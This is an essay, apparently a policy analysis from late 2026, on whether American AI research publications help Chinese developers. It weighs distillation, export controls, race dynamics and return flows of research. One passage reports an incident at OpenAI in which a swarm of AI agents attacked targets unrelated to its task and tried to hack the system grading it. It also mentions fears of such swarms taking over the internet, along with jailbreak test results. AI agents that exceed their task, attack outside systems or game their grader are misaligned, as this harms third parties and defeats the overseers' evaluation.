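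The pace of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of what secrecy might be worth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, while Amodei put the annual fall in the cost of a given level of capability at about fourfold. At a steady pace, six months of progress is worth a factor of about 2.4 (√6) on the first estimate and 2 (√4) on the second. A developer whose methods were all six months ahead could match a competitor with 41 to 50 per cent of the computation. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because competitors make some of the same discoveries during those six months. A single paper would account for only a small part of that advantage.

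Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it both to find new methods and to apply them, so a leaked algorithm would help a laboratory with many chips more than a laboratory with few.

Kaplan's account also changes what we should expect from published papers, because a company that reviews papers for competitive value releases those it thinks will help competitors least, or that it wants to publish for some other reason. The average paper from a leading American laboratory therefore probably helps competitors less today than in 2017, when Google published the transformer. This should somewhat reassure a safety researcher at such a laboratory, but an individual paper on monitoring could still reveal an expensive training secret in passing, which is presumably what Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent.

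As a result, Chinese laboratories have less information about the frontier. DeepSeek stated in its V4 report that the model trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to the national-security publication Lawfare. DeepSeek could compare V4 only with models that American companies had released.

### Weights, outputs and people

American companies can benefit from Chinese research without reading a paper, by building on the weights of Chinese models. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about subjects China censors. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that many American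 start-ups were building on Kimi and Qwen because of their performance and cost. By July 2026 prominent American developers were also building on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that month it was switching to Chinese models to save money, and that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many companies, were all Chinese. A company that only runs Kimi K3 saves money but learns little about how to train a model. Perplexity gained more, because it could start its own training from a model DeepSeek had already trained.

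American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of using distillation to obtain what American laboratories do not publish. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the law and policy forum Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a similar accusation by the White House in April. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's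 Fable. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. The agencies were more cautious about the state's role, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

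Researchers who move to another country take knowledge with them that nobody has written down. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023 after returning to China. One such return may matter more than a large number of papers. But the United States also gained from those who stayed, 41 of whom were working for American companies. The sample excludes people who never left China, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of them now stay at home. Some employers try to slow this kind of movement. Google DeepMind has kept some departing senior researchers from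 working for competitors for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). In a cruder case, American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Distillation makes it harder to estimate the effect of publications. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described are more than ten times the 1.5 million example answers that DeepSeek used in V3's later training, though three companies shared them and many may have been useless. If a Chinese developer trained on such material without disclosing it, readers of its technical report would give the published method too much credit, and an American laboratory that copied the method would get worse results than it expected. This is less of a concern for GRPO, which groups in several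 countries have used with their own data, than for a benchmark score from one company's report.

If distillation contributed as much as the three agencies allege, American laboratories could slow Chinese developers more by detecting fraudulent accounts than by withholding papers. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted by Osmonbekov, attributes the country's progress to its own research. Both explanations can be partly true, and nobody outside the companies has the training data needed to determine how much each factor contributed.

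### American export law and published research

American law places few limits on publishing AI research. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control the transfer of many technologies to other countries, but they do not apply to information that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions, such as by posting a paper on an open website or presenting it at an open conference. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, which they define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted proprietary or national-security restrictions. The policy dates from a 1985 directive by President Reagan, which left such research unrestricted unless the government classified it.

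A company's secret training method falls under the export regulations. If an engineer explains it to a Chinese citizen in California who is not a permanent resident, the conversation counts as an export to China. The company may not need a licence, since the Commerce Department's control list does not cover most AI training methods. Publishing the method also removes it from the regulations altogether. The developer therefore mostly decides whether to share a method, and a safety researcher who intends to publish one does not normally need government permission.

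In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted weights that developers had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A threshold based on computation becomes less useful as algorithms improve, and by Kaplan's account of the computation involved, this one would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

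Some members of Congress have proposed broader restrictions. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban Americans from exporting AI technology to China, importing AI technology or intellectual property from China, or doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Read broadly, the bill would cover downloading DeepSeek's weights. The House of Representatives also approved the SAFE Research Act in 2025, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with certain Chinese institutions. The act would have discouraged joint papers without stopping Americans from publishing alone. Negotiators left it out of that year's final defence bill.

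A ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, because code can be a form of speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so the question is still open.

In late 2026 the American debate was mainly about hardware. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis of technology controls, describes a November Commerce Department rule that closes a loophole through which Chinese developers rented American computing power in overseas data centres. Both future policies it models concern access to chips and computing power. The government has also tried to restrict access to finished models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign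 nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, though the restrictions later ended (PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*, 2026).

### China's proposed export controls

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In August 2020, China added content-recommendation technology to the same catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

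The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. The restrictions could reach ordinary commercial laboratories, because they cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters and models with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but PBS News notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

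The commerce ministry's controls would exempt technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source releases, as well as access to a model through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology. American developers could therefore keep using MLA, GRPO and any Chinese weights they can already download.

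New releases are less certain. A promise of simplified licensing suggests that a developer might need some form of permission before first publishing the weights of a very large model. In July, Reuters reported that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including models the companies had not released. But on 4 November, while the consultation on the draft was still open, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also above the size limit.

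The commerce ministry justified the controls by citing national security and the danger of AI systems that write malicious software on their own. It also called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Chinese analysts told *Global Times* that China once relied on imported technology but now also exports it, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaking abroad. American officials have long made much the same argument about China.

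The draft does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, and the public could comment until 15 November. One part, which requires exporters to register certain overseas technology transfers, took effect immediately on 16 October. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, a Chinese researcher may need permission to publish an AI method that is on the list and not yet public, while an American researcher can publish a new method without a licence.

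## Why help to a foreign competitor might count as worse

American researchers and their employers mostly decide for themselves what to publish, so they have to judge whether a paper that helps DeepSeek does more harm than one that helps Google by the same amount. People who think it does usually give some mix of four reasons: a longer American lead leaves time for safety work, an authoritarian government could misuse powerful AI, Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and American rules cannot restrain them. These reasons apply to different developers. Someone who worries about the lead should object to helping any developer close behind, wherever it is, while someone who worries about carelessness should also object to helping a careless company in California.

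### Time for safety work

In May 2026, Anthropic made a detailed case for protecting the American lead. Its *2028* describes one possible future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and another in which the two countries are about even. The company expects that a close race would lead developers in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects talks with China about safety to go better if the United States is far ahead.

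The safety argument for protecting a lead counts against a publication only if extra time makes AI safer, the leader spends its lead on safety, and the publication shortens that lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the first condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. But he believes an extra year or two of work on today's models, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

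It is less clear that a leader would use its time this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and a lead over China does not reduce that competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress. Amodei's plan includes limits on the pace of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree on among themselves, in some cases with government help. Until they agree, a company may use an extra month's lead over China to work on its next product.

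Each month that American companies slow down while Chinese ones do not shortens the American lead by a month. Estimates from 2026 put that lead at roughly three to eight months, less than the year or two Amodei would like. A slowdown that long would therefore need either a longer lead or Chinese agreement. Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worry that the United States would lose its lead.

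Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at Oxford published a simple model of such races in 2013. Two teams know each other's capability, and either can go faster by lowering its safety level *s*, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. Let *e* be the hostility between the teams, from 0 if a team does not mind losing to 1 if it minds losing as much as a disaster. The highest level of safety at which the leader still wins is

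*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. A publication that adds 0.1 to the follower's capability alone lowers the leader's safety to 0.2, while one that adds 0.1 to both teams' capabilities leaves it at 0.4.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites the Oxford paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his reply to Anthropic in ChinAI. He is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. In a version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low capability but can make it safer at high capability. Ding also expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with China, which means a higher *e* in the formula. If a policy raised Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall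 from 0.4 to 0.375.

Even someone who values a longer lead should not simply multiply the help that goes to China by a weight, because the lead depends on the difference between the two developers' uplifts. The invented monitoring paper from earlier brought an American developer forward by two months and a Chinese one by one, so it lengthened the American lead by a month. Yet a weight of 3 on Chinese uplift raises the paper's estimated harm from 3 months to 5. The paper is still harmful because both developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner, but most of that harm comes from its help to the American one.

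Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI, but it does not ask researchers to publish less. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Kaplan later said that algorithms have dominated recent progress, which gives published methods more importance than Chhabra's testimony suggests. But Amodei also relies on publication. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

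The lead-time argument therefore supports counting help to a close follower as worse, but only if the leader would use the time well. Anthropic's closest followers include OpenAI and Google, and a paper that helped either of them catch up would put more immediate pressure on Anthropic than one that helped Moonshot.

### Powerful AI under an authoritarian government

Anthropic also fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the most capable models. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit on their power. Its main example is Xinjiang, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It adds that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects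 a government to be able to field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years".

Ding disputes the assumption that a capable model brings national power. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through eye-catching weapons. China has cloud-computing giants such as Alibaba, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and industry. ChinAI notes that Anthropic took the figure of "weeks" from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies had shortened their development and testing cycle.

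Ding accepts that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it begins to improve itself. But he points to OpenAI's attempt to build a software product without any hand-written code. The three engineers had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. He expects this kind of reorganisation to be much harder for a whole army or economy. One reader replied that Ding was dismissing the possibility of massive improvement on a short timeline. Events since May give the reader some support. Amodei reported in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next models. But even if developers build models faster, a ministry can still be slow to adopt them.

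Ding's evidence bears more on economic and conventional military strength than on repression or hacking. Chinese security agencies already have the cameras, data and staff to use a better model, and a small team could use one that finds software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find such flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Party would have had first access. Ding sees some validity in this, because Chinese rules might require a laboratory to report vulnerabilities to the government. He adds that the rules are vague about who must report, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

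In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

A published training method takes more steps to reach the police or the army than a finished model does. A developer has to adopt it, use it to train a better model and supply that model to the state. The state can also build on public models without going through a Chinese developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama, whose weights were public. A researcher who worries about political use should therefore pay most attention to what a method is good for. A method for identifying faces in poor footage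 deserves much more concern than one for balancing load across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

This concern is about governments, so it is no reason to object to helping Mistral in France. It also applies within the United States. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would resist, and that existing constitutional protections are not fully equipped for this. Chinese courts and elections restrain the government far less than American ones do, so it is fair to worry more about uses that China's government would control. How much more depends on how much one paper adds to what the government can already do, and most papers on model training probably add very little.

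### Comparing precautions

Most of the figures Anthropic cites against Chinese developers' safety practices date from 2025. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common jailbreaking technique to get round models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also failed to refuse requests related to CBRN weapons far more often than leading American models.

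Anthropic competes with these companies and CAISI belongs to a rival government, but a gap of 94 to 8 is too large for bias to explain. The gap is not the same for every Chinese model, and R1-0528 was more than a year old by late 2026. Anthropic also objects to Chinese laboratories often releasing weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. That objection applies equally to OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo.

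Independent ratings suggest that American companies differ from each other at least as much as they differ from Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba a D−. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek all received a D, so the index gives no reason to prefer Meta to Z.ai. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, which may penalise Chinese developers whose dealings with regulators are private.

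Published safety frameworks vary in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set out which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined Western companies in promising such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework in July 2025. The leading American frameworks are generally more specific, but a framework records what a company intends to do, and the events of 2026 showed how far practice can fall short of that.

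The incident that most worried Amodei took place at OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He says similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

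Days before that essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Trent recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Coxon said the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years. Trent treats such warnings as marketing, but a departing employee gains little from promoting the company.

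None of this proves that American companies are less careful than Chinese ones. Outsiders know about the OpenAI incident because people investigated it and published what they found, and an employee who resigns in San Francisco can explain why in public. The lack of similar reports from Hangzhou is therefore weak evidence that nothing similar has happened there. But CAISI's test measured only whether a model refuses malicious requests. The OpenAI incident was a failure to control agents that no outsider had misused, and a company whose models do well on CAISI's test can still have that problem.

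Carelessness also matters more when a model is more capable, and the most capable models are American. A paper that speeds up a fairly careful leading developer could therefore do more harm than one that gives the same help to a careless developer several months behind.

If the concern is caution, how bad it is to help a developer should depend on that developer's record, and on the 2025 grades, helping xAI would be about as bad as helping DeepSeek. Nationality is a rough substitute for that record, but it has some use because a paper reaches every developer at once, so an author has to consider the average Chinese or American developer rather than a particular one. But when a paper contains a safety method, poor precautions abroad are also a reason to publish, because a developer that has barely started monitoring its agents gains more from a better monitoring method than one that already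 monitors them.

### Rules that stop at the border

If a paper helps an American laboratory build something dangerous, American institutions can still intervene. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to be more open about safety. The federal government can also act quickly. After a hacking incident linked to China, it pressed Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. It could not have done the same with the Chinese model Kimi K3, and nobody could disable that model once Moonshot had released its weights.

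Amodei's plan for pacing AI follows the same reasoning. Anthropic could give outside evaluators access to its work without waiting for anyone, and companies in democratic countries could coordinate with government support. Coordination with China would require negotiation and some way to verify compliance.

But even if the American government can restrain American laboratories, it may not do so. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as aviation authorities can ground aircraft, but in November he was still outlining possible legislation. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

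The Chinese government also regulates its laboratories. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their systems, though much of the assessment concerns political content. An American author who cares about restraint should compare what each government actually prevents. American law does not directly govern what Mistral builds in Paris either, but few people would want to give help to Mistral a high weight, presumably because they trust European regulators to impose similar limits.

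On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan but kept chip controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of that week, the American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Their official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

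Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military agreement. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

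Nothing announced so far limits what a laboratory in either country may train or release, so the dialogue weakens the argument from reach only a little. It could weaken that argument much more if it led to common tests that both governments enforced. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the talks also cover the pace of development and the sharing of AI research. Bessent, by contrast, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Yet he also wants to exchange testing methods, and it would make little sense for an American researcher to withhold a testing method that the Treasury was offering to Beijing.

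Of the four arguments, the one about government reach comes closest to supporting the view that a laboratory's nationality matters, because it depends on which government can give the laboratory orders. By the same reasoning, a researcher in Shanghai has a reason to worry more about helping OpenAI than about helping a Chinese laboratory.

### The same paper in Beijing and Nairobi

Suppose the monitoring paper had three authors, in Boston, Beijing and Nairobi, and each gave triple weight to foreign developers. The American author would count 2 + (3 × 1) = 5 months of harm, the Chinese author (3 × 2) + 1 = 7, and the Kenyan author (3 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 9. The paper has the same effects in all three cases, so the totals can't all measure its harm to the world. They could measure how the paper affects each author's national interest, if the authors believe they owe their own country special concern.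 But an author who wants to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere needs a reason for the extra weight that also holds for colleagues abroad. Differences in caution or in how governments would use AI could be such a reason.

A Chinese researcher can use most of the American arguments against helping American laboratories. Washington restricts the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, and Beijing has no authority over OpenAI, whose agents attacked outside targets. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators suspect that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that it will tighten its controls further. A researcher who shares that suspicion will not see an American lead as providing time for safety work.

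Writers outside the two countries often reject the choice between them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed into a concern that China might use advanced AI to gain "unspecified advantages". American export controls followed in October 2022. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the danger but argues that a coalition of democracies cannot govern it alone. The institute wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central part in setting testing standards. It would give a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

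People outside the United States and China would suffer from a dangerous model whichever laboratory released it. Their developers also depend on research from both countries, as Sarvam in India did for its attention designs.

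## Whether gains in return change the judgement

People who worry that publishing helps Chinese laboratories often hear that those laboratories publish too, so American laboratories benefit in return. Ai2, Microsoft and Nvidia have used GRPO, for example, and Moonshot did much of the work that made Muon usable in large models. This reply works only if such gains reduce the harm of publishing. They do if the harm is the loss of a lead over China, but they make it worse if the harm is that AI develops too fast.

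### One paper counted in three ways

Suppose an American paper brings American developers *a* months closer to a dangerous capability and Chinese developers *b* months closer. Chinese groups then improve on the method and publish the results. Let *r* be the further months American developers gain from Chinese papers that would not have appeared without the American one. The figure *b* includes whatever Chinese developers gain from their own improvements.

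Someone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare would add up all these months. Someone who wants to protect the American lead would subtract the American gains from the Chinese ones. Someone who thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions would add up the months but multiply *b* by a factor *c*, which stands for how much less careful they are:

total speed = *a* + *b* + *r*

lost lead = *b* − *a* − *r*

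speed weighted by incaution = *a* + *r* + *cb*

The table uses illustrative numbers (*a* = 1, *b* = 3, *c* = 2) because nobody has measured these quantities for a real paper.

| Account of the harm | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Lost lead | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Speed weighted by incaution | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A return flow of one month halves the loss of lead. A return flow of two months, which is *b* − *a*, cancels the loss, and anything longer means the paper lengthens the American lead. The other two totals rise as the return flow grows, because an American developer that arrives sooner also has less time for safety work. Changing *c* doesn't alter this. For example, if Chinese developers count as five times as careless, one month of return flow raises the total from 16 to 17.

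Many people care about both speed and the lead. Let λ be the importance of a month of lead compared with a month of total speed. Their harm is then

(*a* + *b* + *r*) + λ(*b* − *a* − *r*) = (1 − λ)(*a* + *r*) + (1 + λ)*b*

Return flow reduces this total only if λ is greater than 1. A month of return flow raises the harm from 5 to 5.5 when λ is 0.5, but lowers it from 8 to 7 when λ is 2.

This creates a problem for anyone who uses a foreign-competitor weight and also appeals to mutual benefit. A weight of 3 corresponds to λ = 0.5, because 1 + λ is then three times 1 − λ. A higher weight brings λ closer to 1 but never above it. So anyone who counts American progress as harmful at all has to count the return flow as additional harm. Only someone who believes that faster American progress is good on balance can treat the return flow as compensation.

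A few people want faster AI progress everywhere. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom points out that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could greatly reduce that rate, someone who gives priority to people alive today might want it sooner. That person would count every month by which shared research speeds up progress as a benefit, including the months that China gains.

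### Whether Chinese openness depends on American openness

OpenAI and Google stopped describing their best models in 2023, but DeepSeek still published MLA, GRPO and R1 over the next two years. This suggests that Chinese laboratories had reasons to share their methods besides American laboratories doing the same.

In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its research. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Asked whether competitors would quickly copy MLA, Liang replied that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that technical staff felt a sense of achievement when others followed their work. He said that openness earned the company respect and that its lasting advantage was a team that had learned to innovate. He also wanted China to contribute "instead of freeriding"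 on technology that Western engineers had developed.

Only the remark about freeriding has much to do with what others publish. It suggests that decades of Western openness helped make DeepSeek open, but a sense of obligation for past work would probably last even if Google delayed another paper.

In May 2026 Liang also gave investors a commercial argument, in a meeting that lasted nearly four hours. A transcript circulated in July. 李 和 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, say that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that it was authentic. But 虎嗅, the news site that published the full text, warns in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript, and that names and numbers may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced it.

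According to the transcript, DeepSeek prices its API to recover the cost of the hardware in about ten months. Another company could download the weights and sell access to the same model, but Liang said it could not match DeepSeek's costs closely enough to profit. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold return, a less efficient competitor could undercut it, and openness would become expensive. He did not make openness conditional on American laboratories being open too. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that the company is likely to keep its most advanced models open.

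Other Chinese laboratories have different motives. Liang said that openness at Zhipu, now Z.ai, seemed somewhat forced. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face told the newsletter AI Proem that open work lets researchers keep public credit and change jobs more easily. Companies use open models for advertising and recruitment, and government and universities have begun to encourage open-source culture.

None of these motives requires American reciprocity, but they could weaken for other reasons. A company that gives away its model to attract attention may stop once it has enough customers. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), elsewhere's collection of 52 remarks from the investor meeting, reports that Liang called openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. He might judge differently if DeepSeek became much larger. China's proposed export controls could also restrict releases. An American researcher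 can't prevent any of these changes by continuing to publish.

A Chinese paper may still depend on an American one for its content. Moonshot could not have written about MuonClip if Jordan had kept Muon private, but its researchers would then have worked on something else and probably published that. Suppose their improvement to an American method advances American developers by a month, while the project they gave up would have advanced them by 0.6 months. The return flow is then 0.4 months, and in the example above the American paper reduces the lead by 1.6 months instead of 1.

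The estimate changes if all American groups stop publishing together. Suppose a year of American papers advances American developers by 12 months and Chinese developers by 20, and Chinese papers advance American developers by 10. If half of that Chinese contribution depends on the American papers, publishing reduces the American lead by 20 − 12 − 5 = 3 months. The loss disappears only if at least 80 per cent of the Chinese contribution depends on them. DeepSeek's stated reasons suggest a lower share, at least in the short run, although a Chinese research community cut off from new American work might eventually contribute less.

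Competition may matter more than reciprocity. Lambert, who works on open models in the United States, argues that the country should invest in them because China is doing so well. If American funders agree, Chinese openness will lead to more American openness, even without a bargain between the two sides.

### Computing power as a multiplier

In one sense, American laboratories gain more from any method that uses chips better, because they have more chips. Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's computation in Moonshot's tests, so a laboratory with 100,000 chips could train as if it had about 92,000 more, and one with 10,000 chips as if it had about 9,200 more.

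Measured in months, the two laboratories gain the same amount if they are otherwise progressing at the same rate. If *g* is the factor by which a method multiplies the useful computation from each chip, and *R* is the factor by which algorithms usually improve it in a year, then

months gained = 12 × log *g* / log *R*

For Muon, *g* is about 1.92. With *R* at 6, the estimate of algorithmic progress mentioned earlier, Muon saves a laboratory 4.4 months, regardless of how many chips it has. If a laboratory's algorithms improve only threefold a year, Muon saves it 7.1 months, because it would have taken longer to achieve the same gain by other means. An efficiency method can therefore save a slower follower more months than it saves the leader, even though the leader gains more computation.

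A method can improve efficiency more at one laboratory than at another. Muon's advantage over AdamW grows with the size of the training batch, which favours laboratories that can spread a run over many chips. Saving memory may matter more to a laboratory that couldn't otherwise run a model. Liang told investors that greater efficiency lets DeepSeek train larger models when chips are scarce, while big companies can add resources instead.

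That difference also affects what American laboratories can learn from Chinese ones. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which translates a selection of his answers, Liang says American companies do not develop skill in controlling costs because they do not have to. If he is right, Chinese papers on efficiency could teach them a skill they lack. But because they do not have to control costs, they could also ignore such papers, as Meta did when it kept grouped-query attention in Llama 4.

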